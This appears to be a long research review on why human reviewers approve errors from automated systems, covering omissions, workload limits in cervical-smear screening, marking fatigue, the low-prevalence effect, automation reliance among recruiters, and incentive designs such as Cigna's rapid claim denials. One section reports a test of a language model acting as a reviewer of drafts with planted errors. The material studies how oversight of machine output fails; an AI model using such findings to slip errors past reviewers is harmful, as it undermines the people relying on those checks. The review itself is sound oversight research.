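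| Cancers that the AI didn't mark | The image | 39% (71% without AI) |
| Clinically significant dictation errors, at transcription | The recording | 91% |
| The same kind of errors, at signing | Mainly the physician's memory | 49% |
| Wrong high-risk labels at the hotline | The call and the full records | 43% |

Reviewers are much better placed to catch errors when they have independent information. The hotline staff could open the records the tool drew on, so they could still see a history of earlier reports even if the tool had counted it as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that this access and the staff's experience of judging calls before the tool arrived both helped. The transcriptionists had a recording of the words the software was supposed to produce. But half of the physicians signed their notes more than 23 hours after the transcript came back, when they may not have remembered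 every dose and date.

An explanation from the same model is a poor substitute for independent information. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians who saw a biased answer from a model often kept their earlier answer or changed it to a worse one, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce this. The estimate of the reasoning's effect is extremely imprecise, but it agrees with the finding that tutors caught fewer of an AI's wrong verdicts when the AI explained them.

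Reviewers can miss an error even when they have the information to catch it. All 20 physicians had the message about the child with diabetic ketoacidosis in front of them, but only five dealt with the error. To notice a contradiction, a reviewer has to read both passages and compare them. That takes effort, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify.

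Expertise helps reviewers catch errors that take judgment to spot. The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right category despite a wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher of two training levels. That study used written cases and needs repeating with more people. But a lack of expertise doesn't explain why physicians signed notes with blanks in them, since anyone could have spotted the blanks.

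### Are omissions harder to catch than wrong statements?

O'Kane and colleagues argue that omissions in AI output are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. In the research they review, AI-generated notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript, and 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were fabricated. About one in six omissions was serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 44% of the fabrications.

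Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers miss omissions more often than wrong statements. The mammogram study with eye-tracking suggests that they do, because readers did worse on cancers that the AI left unmarked and better on healthy tissue that it wrongly marked. But in the patient-message experiment, physicians missed all four errors at about the same rate, although two were wrong statements (the typo and the vaccine guidance) and two were failures to mention an emergency.

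The hotline results suggest the opposite. Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and a score that is too low resembles an omission because the screen gives no warning about a family that needs one.

The dictation study may explain the disagreement, because it counted each type of error before and after each review:

| Type of error | Removed by transcriptionists | Removed by physicians at signing |
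|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 94% | 24% |
| Wrong words | 93% | 42% |
| Extra words | 95% | 18% |

The transcriptionists, who could check the text against the recording, restored missing words as reliably as they corrected wrong ones. The physicians corrected wrong words much more often than they restored missing ones. A wrong word such as "grown mass" for "groin mass" can look odd, while a sentence with a word missing may still read well. For example, one physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed, but the signed note omitted "PRN" (as needed) and listed it as every four hours. Physicians removed extra words least often, perhaps because a fluent addition also doesn't look wrong.

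So reviewers seem most likely to miss an omission when they start from the output and look for errors. They are much more likely to catch it when they start from the source and work out what the output should contain. The hotline staff had to work this way on every call, because the tool gave them a score and left the decision to them.

A teacher signing off on an AI comment can read the essay first or the comment first. Suppose the essay has no counterargument and the comment doesn't point this out. A teacher who reads the essay first may notice the gap and then check whether the comment mentions it. A teacher who reads the comment first sees accurate remarks about evidence and structure, and has no reason to look for a counterargument. If the comment instead praises a counterargument that doesn't exist, the teacher has a claim to check, but still has to open the essay to check it.

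## Does checking decline as the number of items rises?

Checking probably gets worse as the number of items rises, mainly because reviewers spend less time on each one. However, no published experiment appears to have varied how many AI marks or comments one person must approve and measured the share of errors they caught. The evidence comes from studies of people who mark without AI and of laboratory staff who check cervical smears with a computer's help.

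In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, most participants began by marking every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They then suggested concentrating on a subset, including tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. A teacher could keep re-marking every essay in a set of 15, but would soon have to choose which to check in a set of 150. Checking only the highest and lowest marks would miss a common kind of error, because the language models in the Cambridge-led study of psychology assignments bunched their marks toward the middle. The workshops didn't vary the number of tests, so they can't show when reviewers stop checking everything.

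### Do markers get worse the longer they mark?

Long sessions make trained raters somewhat less accurate. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) compared 72 raters who scored spoken TOEFL answers under four schedules. The schedules differed in total scoring time per day and in the length of each unbroken session. Of the roughly 14,000 answers, 5,446 had known scores, or about 76 per rater.

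Raters on shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate and consistent, and got through more work. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions. These differences were among raters who were mostly accurate. That fits the small drop on evening shifts among the 1,329 markers of US English tests.

Teachers seem to have the same problem. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) cites an Israeli study, *Impairment of teacher efficiency during extended sessions of test correction* (Klein and Pat-El, 2003), as evidence that marking many tests without a break makes grades inconsistent.

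A much larger study, *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023), examined how grades varied with a piece of work's place in the marking queue. Its main analysis covers about 10 million human-given grades from a US university's course software, Canvas. Work that a grader marked 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than work in the first ten, roughly the difference between the 50th and 42nd percentiles. ScienceAlert's *Your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment* puts the gap at about 3.5 points out of 100. Comments on the later work were also 0.13 standard deviations more negative, even after the researchers adjusted for the score.

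Tiredness may not explain all of that gap, because graders who put off weak or messy work until the end would produce the same pattern. The researchers found a similar drop when graders didn't follow alphabetical order, but those graders chose their own order, so they too could have left such work until last.

Alphabetical grading provides a better test. Canvas lists students by surname, and when graders follow the list, students whose surnames begin with A come eighth on average and those with Z come 40th. Pei and colleagues found that, compared with grading in a mixed order, following the list raised marks near the start of the alphabet and lowered them near the end. The pattern reversed when graders worked backwards from Z, which is good evidence that position itself affects marks.

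But the surname effect is small. ScienceAlert reports a gain of 0.3 points for surnames from A to E and a loss of 0.3 for those from U to Z. (The paper's text gives an effect about ten times as large, but its chart matches the smaller figure.) If queue position alone caused the 3.5-point drop, the gap between the ends of the alphabet would probably be larger than 0.6 points. Much of the drop probably reflects which work graders left until last.

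Pei and colleagues also found that students were more likely to ask for a regrade when their work came later in the queue, which they interpret as a fall in marking quality. That result is weaker because they ordered the work by the last time a grader changed its score, so a successful regrade request could itself move the work to the end of the queue.

An earlier experiment found drift in the opposite direction. Klein (2002), in *The failure of a decision support system*, had 60 teachers mark 31 compositions, all of which specialists had given 80%. The teachers received them in one of three random orders, so later essays were no better than earlier ones, but marks rose as the teachers went on. The same happened when the teachers re-marked each essay against six separate criteria, so a detailed rubric didn't prevent the drift.

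Klein attributes the rise to mental fatigue, while Pei and colleagues discuss fatigue as one possible reason for a fall. Fatigue therefore doesn't reliably make markers harsher or more generous, so a school couldn't correct for it by adding a point to every essay marked late in a batch.

None of these studies measures what share of the AI's errors reviewers catch. A teacher might keep a steady standard on essays they mark themselves but stop opening the ones that already have an AI mark.

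### What happened when smear screeners sped up?

Cervical-smear screening is closer to sign-off, because a machine scans each slide first and a person then decides how much more of it to examine. Screeners look for cell changes that could lead to cancer. With one US product, the ThinPrep Imaging System, a computer picks 22 small areas of each slide for the screener to view. The screener can report the slide as negative if all 22 look normal, but has to examine the whole slide if any looks abnormal.

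A screener who looks only at the 22 areas is a little like a teacher who reads the AI's comment without opening the essay. The comparison isn't exact, because the imager doesn't suggest a diagnosis that could anchor the screener's judgment.

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, followed three screeners at an Indiana laboratory for eight weeks as they examined 9,667 smears. For the first three weeks, the screeners worked at their usual speed. For the next three, they went as fast as they felt was safe. In the last two, they tried to go about 15% faster still, without a compulsory quota. Nobody told them how to speed up, and colleagues rescreened every smear.

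| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Hours of screening per day | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Smears reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative rate, from rescreening | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The drop in abnormal findings probably came from screeners spending less time on each slide. Longer hours can't explain it, because the screeners' days got shorter as their daily totals rose. They ran out of smears before the end of the shift.

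In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had stopped glancing outside the 22 areas, ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide, and stopped asking colleagues about difficult cases. Two used a timer to keep pace. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. All three said they couldn't work at that speed routinely.

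The study had no comparison group, and the screeners saw different smears in each phase, so a run of healthier patients could also have lowered the number of abnormal findings. But among the cases that screeners reported as borderline, the share that tested positive for HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer, rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. That rise counts against the explanation and suggests that the screeners had started to report only the more obvious borderline cases.

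The misses found by rescreening account for only part of the fall in the rate of smears reported as abnormal. If the mix of patients stayed the same, the drop from 10.4% to 8.3% means that about 65 more abnormal smears went unreported in the last phase than in the first. Colleagues who rescreened the smears found 21 misses in the last phase, only ten more than in the first. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening finds about 30% of missed cases, so those ten would imply about 33 additional misses, roughly half of the 65. The rest could be due to different patients or to borderline cells that the rescreeners also let pass.

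The paper's tables also give different counts of abnormal smears for the last phase. The three screeners' separate totals add up to 267 out of 3,107, or 8.6%, which is close to the headline figure. A summary table lists 300, which would be 9.7% of the same number of smears, and chance could easily explain a fall to that level. There were too few high-grade lesions, the more serious warning signs, to show a clear change.

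A second study supports this result. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* (Elsheikh, 2012) summarises work by Levi and colleagues with three screeners at another laboratory, who used a rival imaging system, FocalPoint. Over six weeks, the screeners' daily load rose from 76.7 to 114.1 slides. The time they spent on the areas the machine had picked fell from 5.5 to 3.7 minutes per slide, and the share of slides they examined in full fell from 38% to 19%. Abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%.

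Screeners who read more slides a day reported few or no additional abnormal findings, based on multiplying their daily load by their rate of abnormal findings. In the FocalPoint study, they reported about 12 abnormal smears a day at both speeds, although they read 49% more slides at the faster one. In the ThinPrep study, they read 35% more slides but reported only about 8% more abnormal findings, up from 9.1 to 9.8 a day. If the patients were similar throughout, screeners signed off most of the extra slides with very little checking.

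Elsheikh's review of the research reports that in most missed cases, the computer had shown the screener at least one area containing abnormal cells. The screener passed the slide after looking at that area, or at least having it in view.

### How did the US come to limit slides per day?

US law limits a cytology screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. According to Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the limit followed a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* exposé of "Pap mills", laboratories that rushed smears through at low cost. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Before the law, some laboratories paid screeners by the case or required them to screen more than 200 slides a day without a computer's help.

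The limit is proportionally lower for anyone who screens for less than eight hours, so someone who works a four-hour shift can examine at most 50 slides. In effect, the law sets a minimum average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Laboratories must also set an individual limit for each screener based on their performance and reassess it every six months.

The number 100 did not come from an experiment. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on cell screening, told Paxton that the original figures "were just decided upon without any scientific backing." But she thinks the limits are one of the main reasons screening has improved since 1988. That is an informed opinion rather than a measured effect, because the law changed other things at the same time.

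When imaging systems arrived, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) roughly doubled the daily limit, to 200 slides with ThinPrep in 2003 and 170 with FocalPoint in 2008. In the ThinPrep trial, six of the eight screeners averaged between 4.2 and 6.1 hours of screening a day. The manufacturer took the pace of the fastest screener, who worked for 4.2 hours a day, and scaled it up to 230 slides over eight hours. This assumes that people screen as quickly and as well in the eighth hour as in the fourth, although workload limits are meant to guard against a decline over the day.

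Regulators clarified how to count slides in 2010. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) explains that a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the machine picked, as one if they examine the whole slide without using those areas, and as one and a half if they do both. The total still can't exceed 100.

By that count, the ThinPrep screeners examined only about 83 slides a day in their fastest phase, and the FocalPoint screeners about 79, so the measured declines happened at workloads that the current rule allows. In 2011, a task force chaired by Elsheikh recommended that laboratories keep their average below 70 counted slides a day, which equals 100 actual slides if one in five is examined in full.

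The higher limit still applies to the current generation of AI. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the manufacturer's instructions for a newer system, counts each AI-assisted case as half a slide. A screener can therefore review up to 200 cases a day if none of them needs a full examination under the microscope.

### Why do comparisons between people find no effect?

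Hologic's own study found almost no relationship between speed and accuracy. Twelve screeners each reviewed about 490 cases with the AI, and their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case. The fastest screener identified 92.3% of the abnormal cases and the slowest identified 98.0%, but the slowest also flagged 27% of the normal ones. Another relatively slow screener, at 116 seconds, had the lowest detection rate, 81.3%.

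This doesn't contradict the Indiana results, because Hologic compared different people working at their own pace, whereas Elsheikh and colleagues asked the same people to go faster.

Suppose an expert needs one minute to catch 94% of errors and a novice needs two minutes to catch 90%. Both could do much worse if their manager halved their time, even though comparing them would suggest that speed does no harm. Likewise, if a school's quickest teacher is also its best reviewer, that doesn't show that a heavy load is safe.

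The Hologic study also had an unusually high share of abnormal cases, about 36%, compared with roughly 10% in the Indiana laboratory at normal speed. Screeners who find abnormalities more often have more reason to keep looking.

Confounding can also make volume look more harmful than it is. In a teacher's busiest week, the essays may also be longer and harder, and the AI may make subtler mistakes on them. Comparing busy laboratories with quiet ones has the same weakness, since they may differ in patients, staff and equipment.

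None of the studies of human reviewers here gave comparable people the same items and randomly assigned how many they had to finish.

| Job | Range of volume | Measured change | Does it show cause? | Did a machine judge first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring TOEFL speaking answers | Shorter and longer shifts and sessions | More accurate and consistent with shorter ones | Probably, since raters worked to set schedules | No |
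| Marking equal compositions (Klein) | 1st to 31st in the stack | Marks rose | Largely, since the order was random | No |
| Marking on Canvas | First ten compared with 50th–60th | Scores 0.2 standard deviations lower | Partly; graders could leave weak work until last | No |
| Smear screening, ThinPrep | 88 to 118 slides a day | Abnormal findings fell from 10.4% to 8.3% | Suggestive; same people, but no control group | Yes, it chose where to look |
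| Smear screening, FocalPoint | 77 to 114 slides a day | Abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5% | Suggestive, for the same reason | Yes, it chose where to look |
| Smear screening, Hologic AI | Median of 46 to 148 seconds per case | No clear link with detection | No; it compares different people | Yes, it chose where to look |

The last column matters because sign-off always starts from a machine's output. The marking studies, which involved no machine, provide the strongest causal evidence. The studies with a machine measure detection more directly but have very few participants.

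### Is the decline gradual or sudden?

The smear research suggests that accuracy holds up at low workloads and then declines, but it doesn't identify a precise point at which the decline begins. Elsheikh summarises a review by Renshaw that compared imaging with manual screening in three ranges of workload:

- Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy.
- Between 60 and 103, screeners with the imager consistently found more high-grade lesions than those without it.
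- Above 103, the imager no longer helped them find more.

The review counted every slide as one, even if the screener looked only at the areas the machine had picked. The imager's advantage disappears at 103, but people don't necessarily start to miss more at that point. Elsheikh (2015) concludes that faster screening cancels out the extra detection from imaging. A laboratory that uses the machine to raise its output can therefore end up no better at finding disease than it was without the machine.

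The three Indiana screeners did not all decline at the same point. The table shows their slides per day and the share they reported as abnormal:

| Screener | Usual speed | As fast as felt safe | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 79 (10.4%) | 87 (12.1%) | 110 (9.8%) |
| Middle | 87 (9.0%) | 100 (8.0%) | 118 (7.8%) |
| Fastest | 98 (11.7%) | 121 (8.2%) | 128 (8.5%) |

The fastest screener's findings dropped as soon as the pace increased, while the instruction was still to go only as fast as felt safe. The slowest screener's findings rose at first, perhaps by chance. The numbers are too small to conclude much about any one person, but they don't support the idea that everyone checks well up to 100 slides and suddenly gets worse beyond that.

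In the Indiana study, all three screeners reported a smaller share of smears as abnormal in the fastest phase than at their usual speed. According to Paxton, some laboratory directors believe certain screeners do better with more slides because they get into a rhythm. That is possible at the lower end of the range.

A controlled test with an AI reviewer shows more clearly how detection can depend on effort. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked AI-written drafts that contained planted errors. The researchers limited how many lines it could look up in the source, with 25 flawed drafts at each limit:

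| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The first lookup helped far more than any later one because the model used it on a suspicious line. It found the error about twice as often as a random lookup would have. Each later lookup added about eight or nine percentage points to the chance of finding the error. People may behave differently, and the test did not measure fatigue, but a teacher with time for only one check would presumably also choose the most doubtful claim.

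This pattern can make overloaded reviewers look productive. Suppose the model has nine lookups. If it uses them all on one flawed draft, it catches one error and misses none. If it uses one on each of nine flawed drafts, it catches about three errors and misses six. A manager who counted only corrections would think the second arrangement was three times as good.

### What can a school take from this?

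The direction of the effect probably carries over to marking. Reviewers with less time per item will read less of the source and let more borderline cases pass. The smear screeners did this even though they were trained professionals and a missed case can be fatal, whereas a teacher approving comments on homework has less at stake.

Doubling the number of slides cuts the viewing time per slide by more than half, because handling a slide and recording the result take a fixed amount of time. Elsheikh estimates this at 91 seconds per slide. At 100 slides in eight hours, that leaves 197 seconds to view the 22 areas on each slide, or 8.9 seconds per area. At 200 slides, it leaves 53 seconds, or 2.4 seconds per area, a reduction of 73%.

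The same arithmetic applies to essays. If a teacher has three minutes per essay and spends one of them opening the file, entering the mark and moving on, two minutes are left for reading. If the stack doubles and the total time stays the same, the teacher has 90 seconds per essay, 30 of them for reading. The time per essay has halved, but the reading time has fallen by three quarters. Better software could shorten that fixed minute, which would help most when the stack is large.

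The limit of 100 slides doesn't show how many essays a teacher can review, because an essay takes longer to read than a slide and its errors are harder to define. The percentage falls in abnormal findings don't measure falls in the catch rate, since nobody knew the true number of abnormal smears. Screeners also look at slides all day, while a teacher may review 30 essays an evening for a week. Because that teacher's sessions are fairly short despite the high volume, the TOEFL results would be less concerning than the smear results would be if each essay got only 20 seconds.

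A direct experiment with teachers is feasible, but it would have to be fairly large. If teachers caught 60% of planted errors in a small stack of essays and 50% in a large one, researchers would need about 385 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten errors per teacher, that means at least 39 teachers per group, and probably more, because some teachers are consistently better than others at spotting mistakes. To separate the effect of hurrying from that of a long session, researchers would also need a third group that reviews the large stack with as much time per essay as the small-stack group.

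## Why do reviewers who could catch errors approve them?

A rested, competent reviewer can still approve errors, for four main reasons. Checking may take more effort than it is worth to the reviewer, or the reviewer may rely on the machine because of its good record. Errors may be so rare that the reviewer overlooks them, or the employer may make approving easier than correcting. Fatigue and heavy workloads can make all four problems worse, but each can occur without them.

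### When is a check worth making?

A check is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Let e be the error rate, d the catch rate when the reviewer does check, L the loss from a missed error and c the cost of checking one output. Then a check pays when:

e × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. If 5% of the AI's marks are wrong, checking is worth the time only if a missed error does more harm than losing 2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 50 minutes. If 0.5% are wrong, the threshold rises to 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. Checking 150 essays takes five hours in both cases, but it catches an average of six errors at the higher error rate and 0.6 at the lower one.

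Skipping some checks can therefore be rational. Few people would spend 50 minutes to prevent one clumsy comment on homework, but many would to prevent an undeserved zero in a final exam. The error rate and the loss also vary within a stack, so a teacher who reads the essays near a grade boundary and skims the rest may be using their time well, even though the other approvals are rubber stamps. The formula also leaves out the harm from needless changes. Such changes made trained tutors less accurate overall than the AI they were checking.

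Reviewers can skip worthwhile checks when someone else bears the loss from an error. Suppose the worry, appeals and extra work from a wrong mark are as bad for a student as losing 300 minutes. One student in five complains, and each complaint takes the teacher 15 minutes, so a wrong mark takes up an average of three minutes of the teacher's time. At a 5% error rate, a two-minute check saves the student the equivalent of 12 minutes on average and the teacher about seven seconds. The student's benefit is six times the time spent checking, but the teacher loses time overall. Most teachers care about their students and so give some weight to the student's loss, but then the checking depends on their goodwill.

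Reviewers can also misjudge the error rate, because an error they approve usually looks the same to them as a correct output. A teacher who rarely checks will find few mistakes and may conclude that the AI makes few. If the teacher believes the error rate is 0.5% when it is 5%, they will skip checks whenever an error would do less than 500 minutes of harm, when they should skip them only if it would do less than 50.

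### Does a better machine make people check less?

A more accurate machine gives people less reason to check its answers, which can make the person and machine less accurate together. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models this mathematically. In the model, a person can accept the machine's answer or put in effort to find the right one, and makes that effort only if the machine's answer is uncertain enough.

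As a simplified example, suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, the effort of checking subtracts 0.2, and checking always finds the right answer. If the machine is wrong 25% of the time, checking gains the reviewer 0.25 on average, which outweighs the effort, so the reviewer checks everything and every decision is right. If the machine improves to being wrong only 15% of the time, checking gains only 0.15, so the reviewer stops checking and accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

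Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications for a software engineering post. They judged whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

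Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three versions, and told them how accurate their version was. They had 12 practice applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's advice. The results cover the remaining 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The table adds the adjusted differences between groups to the averages for recruiters without AI:

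| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, and about as long as those with no AI. The experiment therefore shows that people worked harder than usual with the weaker AI, not that the better AI made them work less than they would have alone. The two AI groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to open parts of an application.

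The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is thin. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). When Dell'Acqua also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have been right about 85% of the time if they had approved all its recommendations unread, but their interventions lowered that to 74%. Collins also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI as well as different accuracy figures. One AI was said to have performed "very well" and the other only "well", which may have affected how people worked. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results for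 time and effort.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of the share of AI errors that recruiters caught. Of every 100 recommendations from the 85%-accurate AI, 15 were wrong. If recruiters followed 74 recommendations and made 74 correct decisions, they must have followed about seven of the wrong ones and caught about half of the errors. The same calculation for the 75%-accurate AI gives a catch rate of around 95%. That seems too high for people who were right only 72% of the time without AI, so we can't tell from these averages how much the catch rate fell.

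Reviewers can sensibly check less as a machine improves, as long as the share of errors they catch doesn't fall too far. If the machine's error rate halves from 10% to 5% but reviewers catch only 50% of errors instead of 80%, missed errors rise from 2% of outputs to 2.5%. A machine that is accurate on average can also do poorly on a particular item. In AlGhamdi's exam, the AI agreed almost perfectly with the human marker on multiple-choice questions but poorly on some written ones. A teacher who came to trust it on multiple-choice questions might also rely on it for written ones.

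*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes a more serious form of reliance, in which a clinician stops judging whether the machine's answer is well supported and applies to the patient. This is a theory, and the paper presents no new data.

### Why are rare errors easier to miss?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on cluttered backgrounds. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

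Wolfe and Van Wert later attributed the effect to two changes. People give up sooner when they haven't found anything, and they need stronger evidence before they report a target. The second change can lower the catch rate without any loss of skill. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 10% of good outputs. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to object and wrongly objects to only 2% of good outputs, then under signal detection theory the catch rate would fall to about 53%.

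Airport screeners show the effect too. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 new US screeners with simulated X-ray images of bags. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did. After the round with many threats, in which they got feedback, they did better in a final round with few threats than they had at the start. The tests were part of their final assessment after training, so they had good reason to pay attention.

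The effect also appears in ordinary medical work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. Some of that improvement may have come from knowing they were being tested.

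Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that this effect almost disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Participants had apparently noticed many of the missed targets just after pressing the wrong key. A teacher can usually reopen an approved comment, but that helps only if they notice the mistake.

These results come from searching images, which differs from checking an AI's comment on an essay. A searcher knows roughly what a tool or a gun looks like, while a teacher may have to compare two passages to notice that a comment is wrong. The closest evidence from a reading task is *Hacking the Human* (2018), in which Sawyer and Hancock had people do clerical work with 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%.

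The effect probably applies to reading AI drafts, since a teacher who has read a hundred sound comments might stop reading a little earlier or give a doubtful comment the benefit of the doubt. But how much the catch rate would fall is unknown, and the 30% miss rate from the tool search isn't a reliable estimate for essays.

Unlike reliance on a good machine, the low-prevalence effect doesn't require trust. The airport screeners had no machine to recommend an answer, and they were looking for threats throughout. A reviewer who distrusts the AI and reads every draft could still miss errors because they are rare.

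### What if rejecting takes more work than approving?

Reviewers may also approve errors they have noticed if correcting them takes extra work. Let k be the time a correction takes, such as the time to fill in a form. Checking is then worthwhile to the reviewer only if e × d × (L − k) is greater than c. In the example with a 5% error rate, a ten-minute form raises the break-even loss from 50 minutes to 60. A reviewer who has found an error has no selfish reason to correct it if the loss to them is worth less than ten minutes of their time.

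In November 2024, the Guardian reported that UK Home Office officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation from a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, but did not have to explain why they accepted one. The tool recommends which cases officials should act on. The report drew on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, which argued that this difference would encourage rubber-stamping. The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI, that it makes work more efficient, and that a person remains responsible for every decision. The documents show an incentive to accept recommendations, but not how many bad ones officials accepted because of it.

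In Poland, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Officially, the profile was advice and a clerk could change it. Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher who studied the system, reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that clerks questioned fewer than one decision in 100. Their reasons for not questioning more included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The government decided to drop the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

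Spanish police use VioGén, a system that estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can raise the risk level but cannot lower it. An external audit by the Éticas Foundation (2022) reported that officers kept the automatic result in about 95% of cases. Juan José López Ossorio, an Interior Ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, told The New York Times in 2024 that there would be more killings and violence without it.

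As with teachers' acceptance rates, these figures only set limits on how many errors people caught. If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most a fifth of those. If VioGén underestimated the risk in 10% of cases, Spanish officers corrected at most half of those. The system didn't let them correct overestimates.

Extra work doesn't always make people defer to a machine. Hotline staff in Allegheny County overrode 43% of the wrong high-risk labels, even though they needed a supervisor's approval.

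### What if an employer counts only speed?

Productivity targets can have the same effect if they count decisions but not mistakes. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her…* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how the US health insurer Cigna tracked its medical directors, the doctors who decide whether it pays for treatment. Nurses usually prepared the cases, so the doctors were signing off on a person's recommendation, not a machine's.

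Cigna allotted four minutes to a request for advance approval of treatment. The reporters reconstructed the productivity score on the company's monthly dashboard by multiplying the number of cases of each type by the time allotted per case, then dividing the total by the hours the doctor had worked. Their formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors. Under it, a doctor who spent eight minutes on every four-minute case would have scored 50%.

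Debby Day, one of the medical directors, found serious errors by working slowly. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a patient's neck as unnecessary, but the injury was to the hip. The company put Day on a plan that required a score of at least 70%, which allowed her about 5.7 minutes for a case allotted four minutes, if she did nothing else. Day said that she and others had asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them.

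Under such a system, a doctor gets no credit for catching an error and loses points for the time it took. Day and another former medical director said that refusing a request was often quickest, because the doctor could paste in the reasons the nurse had already written. Staff called this "click and close".

Cigna told the reporters that it doesn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and that it was unaware of the phrase. It said approving every claim would be quicker than denying it. It described the four minutes as an average, whereas Day understood it as a limit. Cigna said the dashboard mainly helped with staffing, although managers might use it to discuss unusually low scores. It said it didn't tie doctors' pay to denials or speed.

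### How did Cigna deny claims in 1.2 seconds?

Cigna also had a computerised process, PxDx, for claims that patients or their doctors submitted after treatment. It picked out claims in which the procedure and diagnosis didn't match the company's list. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, with one doctor denying 121,000 of them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total.

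A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time. According to former employees, the doctors didn't open patients' files. A doctor who only sees that two codes don't match can't discover that the patient had an unusual reason for needing a test.

Individual checks made little financial sense. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of these claims were worth, so Cigna had often paid them. PxDx let the company deny them cheaply. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim.

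Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a denial. If PxDx wrongly denies $350 claims and every appeal succeeds, the health plan's funder, either Cigna or an employer, pays an average of $17.50 per claim instead of $350. The funder saves money from these errors, so it has no financial reason to pay for checks that would catch them.

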